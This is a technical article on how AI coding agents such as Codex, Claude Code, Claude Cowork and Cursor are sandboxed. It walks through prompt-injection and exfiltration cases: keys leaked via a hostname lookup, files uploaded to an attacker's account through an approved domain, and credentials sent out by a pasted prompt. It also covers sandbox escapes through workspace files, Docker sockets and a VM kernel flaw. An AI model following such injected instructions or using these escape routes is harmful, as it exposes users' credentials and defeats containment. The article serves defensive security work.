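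Commands then ran with a write-restricted token, for which Windows checks every write twice. If U is the set of SIDs for the user and the user's groups, and R is a second list in the token, then

write allowed = (the file's list allows U) and (the file's list allows R).

R contained the synthetic SID, the SID of the current sign-in session and the Everyone group. An attempt to change a private document outside the workspace passed the first check and failed the second. Writes to a folder that Everyone may write to pass both checks, so the design doesn't protect such folders.

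The prototype's control of the network was much weaker. It set environment variables that directed common tools to a dead address, and it placed dummy versions of two remote-login programs ahead of the real ones. A program that ignored the variables or opened its own connection could still reach the network. Windows Firewall can block such connections, but its rules can't match a synthetic SID in a restricted token, and a rule for the user's account would have blocked the user's other programs as well.

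The current version therefore creates two local accounts. Firewall rules block all outgoing traffic from one and do not affect the other. The harness still runs as the user. To run a command, it starts a small helper program under one of the sandbox accounts, and the helper creates the restricted token and launches the command with it.

Windows users can't normally read each other's profiles. This is a benefit in Microsoft's design, but it would have made many ordinary commands fail under Codex's new accounts. OpenAI wanted sandboxed commands to be able to read whatever the user can read, so its setup program grants the two accounts read access to the user's profile. With this access, the separate accounts limit writing and network traffic but offer little privacy. Even without a network connection, a command could read a private key and print it, and the harness would normally return that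 output to the model.

OpenAI had also considered AppContainer, the Windows sandbox for apps with known needs. Wiesen judged it too narrow for an agent that runs shells, build tools and whatever else a task requires. But MXC's process isolation builds on AppContainer, and Holmwood found that firewall rules can match an AppContainer's SID, so blocking traffic doesn't require a second account. OpenAI has since begun working with Microsoft on using MXC for Codex, so it may change its design.

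The two-account version needs an administrator's approval at setup. Changing permissions on large folders can be slow, so Codex does part of this work in the background. OpenAI's documentation lists this version as the preferred one, with a mode based on the user's own account as a fallback. A forum post, *Codex tip*, recommends using a copy of PowerShell in the machine's shared program folder instead of the Microsoft Store version, to avoid "Access denied" errors.

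### A dedicated account on Linux

An administrator can build a similar arrangement on Linux from ordinary accounts and groups:

1. Create an account for the agent and keep it out of every group that confers administrative rights. This usually includes the group that controls Docker, because its members can start a container with access to the whole disk.
2. Close the user's home directory to other accounts, since some distributions leave it readable.
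3. Create a group for the user and the agent, and give it a project folder outside the home directory. Linux requires permission to pass through every folder above a file, so the agent could not reach a shared folder inside a closed home.
4. Set the project folder so that new files in it belong to the shared group.
5. Allow the user to start programs as the agent, but not the reverse.

The kernel then blocks the agent from opening any file in the user's home directory. The agent can still open files in the project folder because both accounts are in the shared group. The Linux firewall can also match outgoing traffic by user ID, so the administrator can block the agent's connections without affecting the user's, as Codex does on Windows.

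File ownership is the most frequent annoyance. A new file belongs to the account that created it, and many programs create files that the group can read but not change, so the user may be unable to edit the agent's work until the administrator changes the default permissions. By default, Git also refuses to work in a repository that another account owns, because the repository's settings can name programs for Git to run. The user can make an exception for the shared project, but this removes that protection.

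Many language runtimes and package managers install into the user's home directory, where the agent can't use them, so the agent needs its own copies or the administrator has to install shared ones. The user and the agent also can't control each other's processes, so if the agent leaves a test server running, the user has to switch to the agent's account to stop it.

The agent's account also starts without any logins, so the administrator has to supply credentials for the code server and the package registry. Copying the user's existing keys would give the agent back every remote permission that the user has. A new key limited to one repository takes longer to set up, but the administrator can later revoke it without locking out the user.

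## Claude Code and Claude Cowork: a process sandbox and a virtual machine

A dedicated account keeps an agent out of the user's private files, but someone then has to give the agent shared folders, tools and logins. Anthropic used two other approaches. Claude Code, its coding agent, runs under the developer's own account and can run its shell commands in a sandbox. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work released in January 2026, was designed to run its code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explained both designs and several ways they had failed.

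The designs differ mainly because the two products have different users. A developer can usually read a shell command and judge what it will do. Anthropic doesn't expect this of an office worker, so it wanted a boundary for Cowork that didn't depend on the user's judgement.

### Why approval prompts were not enough

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but prompted the user for approval before the agent changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93 percent of these prompts, a figure Chen and Lin cite. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests were probably harmless, but Anthropic also found that users paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. This problem appeared within weeks of the launch.

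Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Supervising by interruption depends on noticing a mistake in time, which is harder when the agent writes long commands or several agents work at once.

With the sandbox on, commands that stay inside the boundary can run without a prompt. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that this reduced prompts by 84 percent in use within the company. A developer who used to see 100 prompts would now see 16, and nobody would review the commands behind the other 84. The boundary has to contain any of those commands that a careful reviewer would have refused.

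Auto mode is another way to reduce permission prompts. According to Anthropic, its classifier blocks about 0.4 percent of harmless commands and misses about 17 percent of actions that go beyond the agent's task. Anthropic recommends auto mode as an extra layer inside a sandbox.

### How each boundary restricts a command

| | Claude Code with the sandbox on | Cowork session on the user's computer |
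|---|---|---|
| Kernel that runs the command | The computer's own | A separate Linux kernel |
| Files it can read by default | Nearly the whole disk | Selected folders and the virtual machine's own files |
| Files it can change by default | The working folder and a temporary folder | Selected folders, within the limits of their mount mode |
| Processes it can see | On Linux, those in its own sandbox | Those in the virtual machine |
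| Network | Approved domains, through a proxy | Approved domains, through a filter |

On Linux, Claude Code starts sandboxed commands through bubblewrap, a program that sets up a restricted view of the system and launches another program inside it. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, describes a typical arrangement in which bubblewrap presents the whole disk as read-only except for chosen folders, and creates separate namespaces for users, processes and the network. On macOS, Claude Code uses Seatbelt, which attaches a set of rules to a process. The kernel applies these rules whenever the process or one of its children tries to open a file or a network connection.

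Both tools can withhold a file that the user's account may read, because the kernel applies the sandbox's limits in addition to the account check. Let A(u) be the set of actions open to the account, as before, and let S be the set that the sandbox permits. A sandboxed command can perform only the actions in

A(u) ∩ S.

Suppose a developer denies the sandbox access to the folder that contains their cloud credentials. Sandboxed commands can't open the folder, but the developer's text editor still can because it runs outside the sandbox, even though both use the same account. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks the request. On Linux, bubblewrap hides the files, as in the setup that Apache Magpie describes. Changing the permissions on the files wouldn't separate the two, because it would affect the editor as well.

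The default settings protect the rest of the disk from changes, but S still includes reading almost everything. Anthropic warns in its sandbox documentation that commands can read credential files unless someone adds a rule against it, and that Claude Code has no built-in list of such files.

The sandbox also limits access to other processes. On Linux, a sandboxed command normally gets a fresh process list, so it can't read the environment variables of the developer's other programs, which all three agents did in the tests by Li and colleagues. The command still inherits Claude Code's own variables unless the developer removes or masks them. macOS has no process namespaces, so a Seatbelt profile has to specify which other processes a command may inspect or signal.

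Bubblewrap can cut a program off from the network completely, but it has no rules for individual hosts, as *Sandlock* (2026) points out. Claude Code therefore runs a proxy outside the sandbox and makes it the only way out. The proxy compares the requested hostname with a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. Programs find the proxy through environment variables, much as they did in Codex's first Windows prototype. Unlike in that prototype, a program that ignores the variables gets no connection.

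The sandbox would have prevented a leak that Claude Code's command approvals missed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack in which a hidden instruction in a code file made the agent read API keys from the project. The agent then put the keys into a hostname and ran an ordinary network test on it, which Claude Code allowed without approval. Looking up the hostname sent the keys to the attacker's server. A sandboxed command can't make that lookup because the lookup doesn't go through the proxy.

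In Cowork, the code runs inside a virtual machine on a Linux kernel separate from the host computer's, under a hypervisor supplied by Apple or Microsoft. The virtual machine's accounts and processes are also separate from the host's. The user's home directory isn't in the virtual machine, so nobody has to remember to withhold the credentials in it. Instead, Cowork mounts a workspace folder the user selects and Claude's own settings folder.

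The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, a protected store for passwords and keys. The virtual machine receives a single-session token with limited permissions, and Anthropic can revoke that token without signing the user out.

Anthropic designed two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms to hold even if the agent gained full administrator rights inside the virtual machine. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, security researchers nevertheless escaped the virtual machine in July 2026 by combining a flaw in its kernel with a writable connection to the host's files. The Next Web also wrote that Anthropic closed their report as "informative" without a direct fix, then released a version that ran in the cloud by default.

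Cowork still has a local mode, but only for existing desktop installations. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that on the Pro and Max plans, local mode covers only tasks started on the device before 6 October 2026. Cloud sessions run in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, they can reach local files, local MCP servers and the user's browser through the desktop app while it is open.

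### Sharing a folder with the virtual machine

An agent that could reach none of the user's files would be of little use, so much of Cowork's safety depends on how it shares them. It can mount a folder in three modes:

- **Read-only.** The agent can use the files but can't change them. It can still send their contents to any destination that the network rules allow.
- **Read-write.** The agent can create, change and delete files.
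- **Read-write without deletion.** The agent can edit files but can't remove them. This prevents many accidents, although a program that may rewrite a file can still replace its contents with nothing.

Symbolic links can expose files outside a shared folder. Suppose the folder contains a link called "archive" that points to the user's private keys. If the program that enforces the sharing rules checks the path before following the link, it approves the request because the path is inside the folder, then opens the keys outside it. The program should resolve the link first and check the real location, as Gemini CLI's file tool does.

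Companies can restrict which folders employees may mount. This can keep users from sharing an entire home directory for convenience, which would undo much of the benefit of the virtual machine.

### How an employee's prompt sent out cloud credentials

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested an attack that relied on tricking an employee instead of planting text in a file. The researcher sent a colleague an email that looked like an ordinary request for help and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

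All 25 runs used the same prompt, so they show only that this prompt worked reliably. On a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, about 0.1 percent of single attempts had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7. But defences against injection were little help in the exercise because the instruction came from the user, so a classifier had nothing suspicious to detect. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing.

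A rule against reading the credentials folder would have stopped the theft at the first step. In Claude Code, this rule has to cover both the shell and the built-in file tool. If a developer blocks the folder only in the sandbox settings, the file tool can still read it, and the model can pass the contents to a shell command. A permission rule that denies reading the folder covers both when the sandbox is on, because Claude Code applies the rule to every sandboxed command, including scripts.

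An egress rule that blocked the outside address would have stopped the last step. By default, a sandboxed command in an interactive session has to wait for a decision before it can reach a new domain. In the mode where users approve actions themselves, the employee who had just agreed to run the prompt would make that decision. Anthropic offers a strict setting that makes the proxy automatically block any domain not on its allowlist. This setting matters even more in bypass mode, where the proxy otherwise lets commands connect to unlisted domains. The web-fetching tool needs its own rule because it doesn't use the sandbox's list.

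Either rule would have been enough here, but an administrator still has reason to use both, because someone may forget to list a folder, and an allowed domain may accept uploads from strangers.

Claude Code can also let a command use a credential without revealing it. On Linux, the command reads a copy of the credential file that has a placeholder instead of the secret. When the command sends a request to an approved host, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value. To do this, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which it does only if the user turns on an experimental setting.

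In Cowork, code in the virtual machine would not have found the credentials file unless the user had shared the folder containing it.

### What remains outside the boundaries

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and on Windows works only through the Linux subsystem. It covers shell commands and the programs they start, while the file and web tools follow Claude Code's own permission rules. Local MCP servers and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points) run with the user's full access. An agent whose shell can't read a private file may therefore get the contents from an MCP server that can.

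*Harness Engineering* reports that the developers of another agent, Pi, chose not to build a partial sandbox because it "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover MCP servers, and users who assume it does could make that mistake. But it does cover build scripts, tests and downloaded packages, which run as shell commands and include much of the code a developer has never read.

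The harness also sits outside the sandbox and can grant exceptions. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can request to rerun it outside. Depending on the permission mode, the user or a classifier decides, or Claude Code runs it without a decision from either. An allowlist entry for the command also approves the rerun, so the entry can exempt the command from the sandbox, as it does in Cursor. An injected instruction could exploit this, or a tired user could approve the request without reading it.

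Administrators can turn these retries off. If the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. Administrators should also enable the setting that prevents Claude Code from starting in that case.

The developer can isolate the file tools, hooks and local MCP servers by running all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime. Anthropic recommends this for unattended work because the shell sandbox alone doesn't cover those components.

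Cowork originally had this fuller isolation. The agent loop, which sends messages to the model and carries out the model's tool calls, ran inside the virtual machine along with everything else, so no outside process could exempt a command. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and couldn't help the user fix the problem. Anthropic therefore moved the loop to the host and left only shell commands and generated code in the virtual machine.

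Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host. Inside the virtual machine, they were harder to audit and could break when Anthropic updated the virtual machine. Some also had to communicate with programs on the host, such as databases, and could never have worked inside.

Anthropic says that moving the loop had minimal impact on security because the virtual machine still confines the agent's code. This is fair as far as the code is concerned. In Cowork, shell commands fail if the virtual machine is unavailable, whereas Claude Code by default runs them unprotected if its sandbox is missing. But Cowork's file and web tools now depend on permission checks in the application, like the per-tool checks that Li and colleagues tested. A mistake in one of those checks could expose files that the virtual machine would have blocked access to.

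The MCP servers are a larger exception, because the virtual machine does not restrict them. Anthropic treats them like any other software a user installs, and lets administrators disable them on company computers. The feature that lets Claude control the mouse and keyboard also acts on the user's real desktop, as Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* points out.

### What security software can no longer observe

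Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. It can observe Claude Code's commands, even sandboxed ones, because they run as ordinary processes on the host. Cowork runs the agent in a virtual machine, which protects the host but also prevents the software from inspecting the programs inside. The software shows the company's security staff only a single hypervisor process.

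Anthropic partly addresses this by letting administrators collect event logs from Cowork. The logs don't replace live monitoring, so an analyst may learn about a data theft only after it has happened. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* stated that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs or in the Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records. By October, the Compliance API included Cowork activity, but security software on the host still couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. It can't monitor cloud sessions either.

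A company that depends on such software may reasonably prefer a process sandbox with strict rules, even though a virtual machine separates the agent from the host more thoroughly.

### A leak through an approved domain

In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed how an attacker could steal files from Cowork without breaking out of the virtual machine, as Willison (2026) reported. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own servers to work, so their domain was on its list of approved destinations. The same domain offers a service for uploading files. The attack had five steps:

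1. The attacker prepared a file with hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account.
2. The user put the file in the folder shared with Cowork.
3. Claude read the file, followed the instructions and collected other files from the folder.
4. Claude sent these to Anthropic's upload service with the attacker's key. The egress proxy found the destination on its list and let the request through.
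5. Anthropic's servers accepted the key and stored the files in the attacker's account, where the attacker could download them.

The virtual machine worked as designed. Claude read only files the user had shared and contacted only an approved domain. The proxy had no rule about whose account would receive the data.

The agent used the user's permissions to read the files and the attacker's key to put them where the attacker could collect them. A narrower token for the user would not have helped, because the attacker supplied a different one. In most misuse of credentials, by contrast, the agent has more authority than its task requires.

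Anthropic concluded that an entry on a domain list grants access to every function that the domain offers. The company added another proxy inside the virtual machine, which intercepts traffic to its API and checks the credential as well as the destination:

old rule: allow = (destination approved)

new rule: allow = (destination approved) and (token belongs to this session)

If the agent now tries to upload files with an attacker's key, the proxy rejects the request. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere on the agent's behalf. The proxy has to be in the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

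The fix covers only Anthropic's API. Any other approved domain where strangers can open an account and receive files may allow the same kind of leak. The proxy also runs inside the virtual machine, so code that gained administrator rights there could probably interfere with it. In the newer cloud sessions, all traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox.

Claude Code's sandbox can have the same problem. A developer who runs the whole program in Anthropic's runtime has to allow the API's domain, or Claude Code can't contact the model. By default, the runtime's proxy checks only the hostname and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't check whose key a request contains. The shell sandbox avoids this unless the developer adds the domain to its allowed domains, because Claude Code contacts the model from outside the sandbox.

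Anthropic also concludes from its incidents that established components, such as hypervisors and system-call filters, held up better than the ones it had written itself, including the proxy that let the files through. That is a good reason to review custom components first, although the July escape involved a flaw in the Linux kernel, one of the most closely examined programs.

### Whether the boundary should judge the purpose of an action

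*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that operating-system controls have a more basic limitation. The kernel can decide whether a process may write to a file, but it can't distinguish a write the user requested from one caused by a false note planted in the agent's memory, because both produce the same system call. Similarly, a prompt injection inside a tool's reply is valid data and breaks no rule about files or connections. The paper calls such controls "semantically blind".

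The proposed system, AgentKernel, adds information about meaning before the operating system enforces a limit. It labels each piece of incoming text with its source and keeps the labels when the agent stores information in memory. When the agent wants to use a tool, fixed rules compare the request with the agent's permissions and the tool's declared needs, and a language model reviews unclear cases. AgentKernel then produces a list of files and network destinations for that one call, and the Linux kernel enforces it on the tool and every program the tool starts.

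Permissions from different sources can only narrow the result. If the developer permits the set D, the operator permits O and the current context permits C, the agent receives

D ∩ O ∩ C.

*AgenticOS* (2026) goes further and proposes denying the agent direct access to general system calls and giving it single-use permissions based on a declared task. The boundary would then check whether an effect fits the task rather than whether a process may use a resource.

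The approved-domain leak supports this argument. If the user had asked for a summary of some documents, uploading them to a stranger's account would not have been part of the task. A system that tracked where the instruction came from could have flagged the upload as suspicious, but the domain list could not.

But the credential exercise supports the opposite conclusion, because the instruction to send out the credentials came from the user, whose text AgentKernel gives a high level of trust. A check on the user's apparent intention might well have approved the request, while a sandbox that withheld the credentials would have stopped it whatever the user's intention.

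Anthropic's fix for the leak didn't require a judgement about meaning either. The proxy only had to check whose token the request carried and apply a fixed rule. Some failures that look like misunderstandings are gaps in a rule, and an exact rule is easier to test than a model's opinion.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, makes the general case for fixed limits. It treats the model as untrusted and calls for enforcement outside it, so that the limits hold whether a harmful request comes from an attacker, an error or the model's own aims. The paper objects to using another language model as the final judge because that model's decisions are unpredictable and attackers can manipulate it too. An administrator can also tighten the limits by replacing S with a smaller set, and everything the old sandbox blocked remains blocked,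 provided that the enforcement works.

Zou and colleagues accept much of this. They keep the operating system as the last line of defence because checks on meaning can fail, and a malicious tool can do more than its request suggests. So the two sides disagree mainly about how much to build on top of the sandbox. For now, there is better evidence for the sandbox. AgentKernel's speed and resistance to attack have not been fully tested, and some of its checks depend on language models. It also assumes that the agent can reach its tools, files and model only through AgentKernel, which would be hard to guarantee on a developer's own computer.

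In the leak, the virtual machine limited the loss to the folders the user had shared. The attacker couldn't use the same method to get the passwords in the host's keychain or documents elsewhere on the disk. This would make a great difference to a user who had shared one folder of drafts, but it might make very little to someone who had shared a company's client records.

A boundary could also label data and restrict where it goes after the agent has read it. This is called information-flow control, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends it alongside sandboxing. The system could mark the shared files as private and refuse to send anything derived from them to another account. But a language model processes all its input together. If it reads one private file and ten public web pages, the system has to treat everything it writes afterwards as something that may contain private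 information. Soon nearly all of the agent's output is labelled private, and the rule blocks ordinary work as well as theft.

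## Files and services that carry an agent's influence out of its sandbox

Besides leaking private data, an agent can cause actions outside its sandbox. It can write a file in its workspace that a program outside the sandbox later runs with the user's full authority, or it can ask a background service to do something that the sandbox forbids.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways around the limits of four coding tools: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, Google's editor for programming with agents. In almost every case, the agent followed the rules of its sandbox. Four findings involved project files that other programs treated as code. One involved Docker, which runs programs in containers, and another involved a sandbox profile with gaps. The seventh was the flaw in Codex's list of safe Git commands.

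The researchers work for Pillar Security, and their series recommends the kind of monitoring software that Pillar sells for developers' computers. The findings are still well supported. Cursor and OpenAI fixed five of them, at least in part, and Google classed the other two as valid vulnerabilities. But the series doesn't measure how often attackers use these routes.

### How a permitted file leads to an unconfined action

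The four findings about project files follow the same chain:

confined agent → file in the workspace → program outside the sandbox → identity of that program

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the bug report contains planted instructions.

1. The agent follows the instructions and writes a settings file in the project. The sandbox allows this because the agent may change files there.
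2. The developer's editor, which runs outside the sandbox, finds the file and loads it.
3. The file names a program, and the editor starts it.
4. The program opens the developer's cloud credentials. The kernel allows this because the program runs under the developer's account and has no sandbox.

The sandbox and the kernel both work correctly here. The new program is a child of the editor, so it doesn't inherit the agent's sandbox. Lampson's rule about called programs doesn't apply, because the agent never calls the editor.

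The earlier notation shows how much the agent gains. A sandboxed command can directly perform the actions in A(u) ∩ S, where A(u) is everything open to the account and S is what the sandbox permits. Let W be the set of files the agent may write, and let H be the set of programs outside the sandbox that run code from a file in W. If each program h in H runs without restrictions under an identity i(h), the agent can eventually cause any action in

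(A(u) ∩ S) ∪ ⋃ A(i(h)), over all h in H.

If H contains even one program running under the user's account, this set includes all of A(u), as it would without a sandbox. A program that reads only harmless preferences from the workspace, such as a colour scheme, doesn't belong in H.

A stronger boundary around the agent limits only what the agent can access directly. An agent with its own Linux account can't open the user's private files. But if the user's editor runs code from the project folder they share, code the agent writes there can open those files. The same is true of an agent in a virtual machine if its workspace is a folder on the host.

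A sandbox still limits an agent that can write the future inputs of other systems. It blocks direct theft and stops accidents, such as a mistaken command that would delete files outside the workspace. An attack through a file the agent writes needs a program that will run it, and sometimes must wait until that program next starts. Cohen and colleagues' conclusion that such an agent "was never sandboxed in the first place" therefore goes too far.

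### Task settings, language environments and Git metadata

In all four cases, the program that ran the code did so under the user's account.

| Product | What the agent could write | Program that trusted it | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | Task settings for the editor | The editor | No fix reported |
| Cursor | Hook settings in Claude Code's format | Cursor | 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The Python interpreter in a project's virtual environment | Microsoft's Python extension | 3.1.2 |
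| Cursor | Git metadata outside its usual folder | The editor's Git extension | 3.0.0 |

Cursor and Antigravity both derive from VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, which lets a project store shared tasks such as building the program or starting a test server. In Antigravity, the agent could write a task file despite Secure Mode, and the editor later ran the task automatically.

Hooks serve a similar purpose, but the agent's own activity triggers them. Exploit Intel's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via Claude hook configuration* reports that Cursor could run hook commands from a workspace file when the agent finished its turn, without the user's specific approval. The hooks could also keep working in later turns. Because Cursor accepted settings in another product's format, a rule that protected only Cursor's own settings would have missed the hooks.

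The Python finding involved Microsoft's Python extension, which Cursor's developers didn't write. The extension looks for virtual environments, folders that each hold the libraries and interpreter for one project, so that it can offer them to the user. When it found one, it also ran the interpreter inside. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* (2026), an agent in Cursor's sandbox on macOS could replace the interpreter, and the extension would then run the replacement outside the sandbox.

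Cursor's sandbox failed to fully protect Git metadata more than once. A repository's settings can name helper programs for Git to run, and its hooks run automatically at certain points. Intruder, a security company that tracks published flaws, lists an earlier case in which Cursor's agent could write to these files because the sandbox didn't protect them properly. Cursor fixed this in version 2.5. Pillar then found that Cursor's rules covered metadata only in the folder with the standard name, `.git`, although Git can also follow a pointer to another folder.

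OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex makes the standard Git folder read-only inside the workspace. If the project has a pointer file instead, Codex also protects the folder it points to, which is the one Git will actually use.

### Sandbox profiles that allow whatever they don't list

Pillar's other Antigravity finding concerned the sandbox itself. On macOS, a Seatbelt profile sets a default and lists exceptions. Antigravity's allowed everything by default and blocked particular operations.

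Let O be the set of operations the operating system offers, D the operations on a denylist and P those on an allowlist. The two kinds of profile permit

allow by default: S = O \ D

deny by default: S = P.

If a new version of macOS adds a service, a sandbox profile that allows by default lets the agent use it until someone adds it to the profile's denylist. A profile that denies by default, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, blocks the service until someone adds it to the allowlist. Allowing by default has the same weakness as a command denylist, and an operating system has many more services and combinations of services than a vendor can easily review. Antigravity's profile let the agent reach some features that could start a program outside the sandbox.

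The stricter default takes more work because compilers, package managers and language runtimes depend on parts of the operating system. When Codex restricts reading on macOS, it can keep common tools working by adding selected system permissions instead of opening the whole system folder, but someone has to maintain those permissions as the tools change.

*One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that the macOS sandbox profiles of Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI denied access by default. This closed the route Pillar had used in Antigravity, but all three products still let an agent reach the Docker daemon if the user had turned on network access.

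### Why access to Docker's socket grants its identity

Developers control Docker through a client program, which sends requests through a local socket to a daemon that creates and runs the containers. The daemon normally runs as root, the administrator account on Linux, although Docker also has a rootless mode.

According to Docker, the daemon can share any folder on the host with a container, including the whole disk, without limiting what the container may change. If the kernel denies a user access to a file but lets them connect to the daemon's socket, the user can ask the daemon for a container that includes the file's folder. The container can then read or change the file because the daemon has permission to open the folder.

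Anyone who can use the Docker daemon's socket can do whatever the daemon can do to the host's files, so Docker warns that only trusted users should control the daemon. How much access a service gives its users depends on the requests it accepts. A daemon that could only report the battery level would give them very little, even if it ran as root.

An agent's sandbox restricts the Docker client but not the Docker daemon, which was already running before the agent started. The client only sends the daemon a message through a socket, and ordinary permissions on that socket don't stop the agent if it runs under the account of a user who is allowed to control Docker.

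The effect was slightly different on the Macs in Pillar's tests, where Docker Desktop runs its containers in a virtual machine but can share the user's files with them. NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026) records that an agent in Cursor's sandbox could gain read and write access to the user's home directory and run commands with the user's privileges. This falls short of a Mac administrator's access but includes nearly everything the sandbox was supposed to withhold.

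The macOS sandbox treats a connection to a local socket as a network operation, so a developer who turned on network access to download packages could also let the agent connect to Docker.

Other local services can create the same problem. Cohen and colleagues mention build daemons, language servers, databases and device emulators. Anthropic gives the example of Windows Subsystem for Linux, which starts Windows programs by sending a request to the Windows host through a socket. Claude Code's sandbox can block that socket only if the user has installed an optional filter. Without the filter, a command inside the Linux sandbox can start a Windows program outside it.

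### How the vendors responded

Cursor fixed all four findings that affected it. Version 3.0.0 fixed the hooks, Git metadata and Docker findings, and version 3.1.2 fixed the Python one. The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026) dates the release of Cursor 3.0 to 2 April, so users who updated promptly had three of the fixes more than three months before Pillar published the series.

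OpenAI patched the Codex allowlist flaw and paid a bounty for it. It also paid for the Docker report and agreed that the behaviour was unintended. However, it classed the report as informational and declined to issue a CVE number, on the grounds that the problem depended on the user's configuration. In Codex's current permissions model, a network proxy denies access to local sockets unless the active profile allows them.

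This argument is fair for the default settings, since Codex's commands normally have no network access. But according to OpenAI's documentation, the proxy is also off by default, and network access without it is unrestricted. So a user who turns on network access should check that the proxy is on too before relying on the socket rule.

The Gemini CLI team told Lisichkin that the Docker behaviour wasn't a bug, since its documentation already explained the risk. Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* describes the Docker issue as resolved, but Lisichkin reports a fix only for Cursor.

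Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their ratings because an attacker would have to deceive the developer or rely on the developer trusting a repository with hidden instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, citing Neowin, reports that Google did not patch either flaw.

Google's reasoning has some merit, because a developer who trusts a malicious repository will probably build it or run its tests, which may let the attacker's code run without an agent's help. Pillar objects that working with a poisoned repository is the everyday risk that coding agents introduce. Developers also turn on sandboxes partly because they can't inspect every file in a project. Google's assessment is a reasonable basis for fixing other flaws first, but it is a weak reason to leave a gap in a sandbox meant to contain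 an agent that has followed hostile instructions.

Techzine notes that another security company, Cymulate, had described a similar method earlier in 2026, in which a program outside a sandbox ran configuration files created inside it. Pillar's series adds evidence that several vendors made the same kind of mistake.

### Protecting files that can run code

The most direct remedy is to remove dangerous files from W, the set of files the agent may write. In its default mode for editing a workspace, Codex makes the Git folder, two folders of agent settings, and everything inside them read-only. This keeps the agent from changing settings that other tools rely on, while leaving the rest of the project writable.

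OpenAI's *Permissions* recommends that users who write their own rules start from a built-in profile, so that these protections carry over. A user who starts with an empty profile has to remember to add them. OpenAI's example also makes development container settings files read-only, because an editor may use them to set up its working environment.

The protection blocks some ordinary work. Git writes to its metadata folder when it records a commit, so a sandboxed agent can't commit its own changes without an exception. A project may also need the agent to update its editor tasks or hooks.

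A list of protected files will also be incomplete. Docker warns about files that run during normal development, including editor tasks, build files, package scripts and configuration files for automated testing services. A coding agent often has to edit some of these to do its job. OpenAI also treats shell startup files and shared folders as sensitive, because other tools or people may later run what the agent writes there.

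The later program may even run on another computer, for example as part of a testing service with access to deployment credentials. Making a few local folders read-only doesn't protect that service.

### Restricting the programs that read the files

Another approach is to leave the files writable but confine the programs that use them. Cohen and colleagues recommend that helper programs run under the same policy as the agent where possible. If a Python extension ran project interpreters inside the agent's sandbox, a replaced interpreter could do only what the agent could already do.

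An editor's developers can move their own helpers into the sandbox, but they can't assume that every extension from the many other companies will work there. Some extensions need network access, login keys or folders outside the project.

Claude Code also starts language servers, which analyse code for the editor, and commands that fetch keys or update the status line. According to Anthropic, these run outside the shell sandbox, like hooks and local MCP servers, so confining them requires a boundary around all of Claude Code.

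Codex users can work in a development container, which keeps the project and its tools away from the host. Some users turn off Codex's own sandbox inside the container, and OpenAI warns that a malicious project could then send out anything the container holds, including Codex's credentials.

Exceptions to a sandbox can give an agent new ways to act outside it. Claude Code lets users exempt a tool that won't work inside the sandbox. Anthropic warns that if this tool acts on a file in the working folder, Claude can write the file and then run the tool outside the sandbox. The exemption therefore also covers any instructions the tool takes from the project, though the user may think of it as permission for one trusted tool.

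### Blocking sockets and its side effects

A sandbox can also block access to daemons. When Codex's proxy controls a command's network access, it permits only the local sockets the user has listed. OpenAI describes socket access for tools such as Docker as an escape hatch to use sparingly. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation warned that allowing Docker's socket would effectively give a sandboxed command access to the host.

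Blocking every socket also breaks useful programs. Many developers keep their login and signing keys in a key agent, a background program that signs data on request without revealing the keys. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting* reports that signed Git commits fail inside its Linux sandbox because Git can't contact the key agent. Claude Code's socket filter on Linux can't make an exception for one named socket, so the user has to allow all sockets, run the signing command outside the sandbox, or sign the commit later.

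A narrower exception would help, but even access to a key agent lets a program use some of the user's identity. Docker Sandboxes can forward a connection to the key agent into a virtual machine. The private keys stay on the host, but programs in the virtual machine can request signatures made with them. A program that can also reach a server that accepts one of those keys may be able to log in as the user.

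Rootless mode limits the damage from access to Docker, but it doesn't fully contain an agent running under the user's account. If the daemon runs as that user, a caller can't obtain root's authority through it but may still obtain the user's authority, A(u), which is more than a sandbox should allow.

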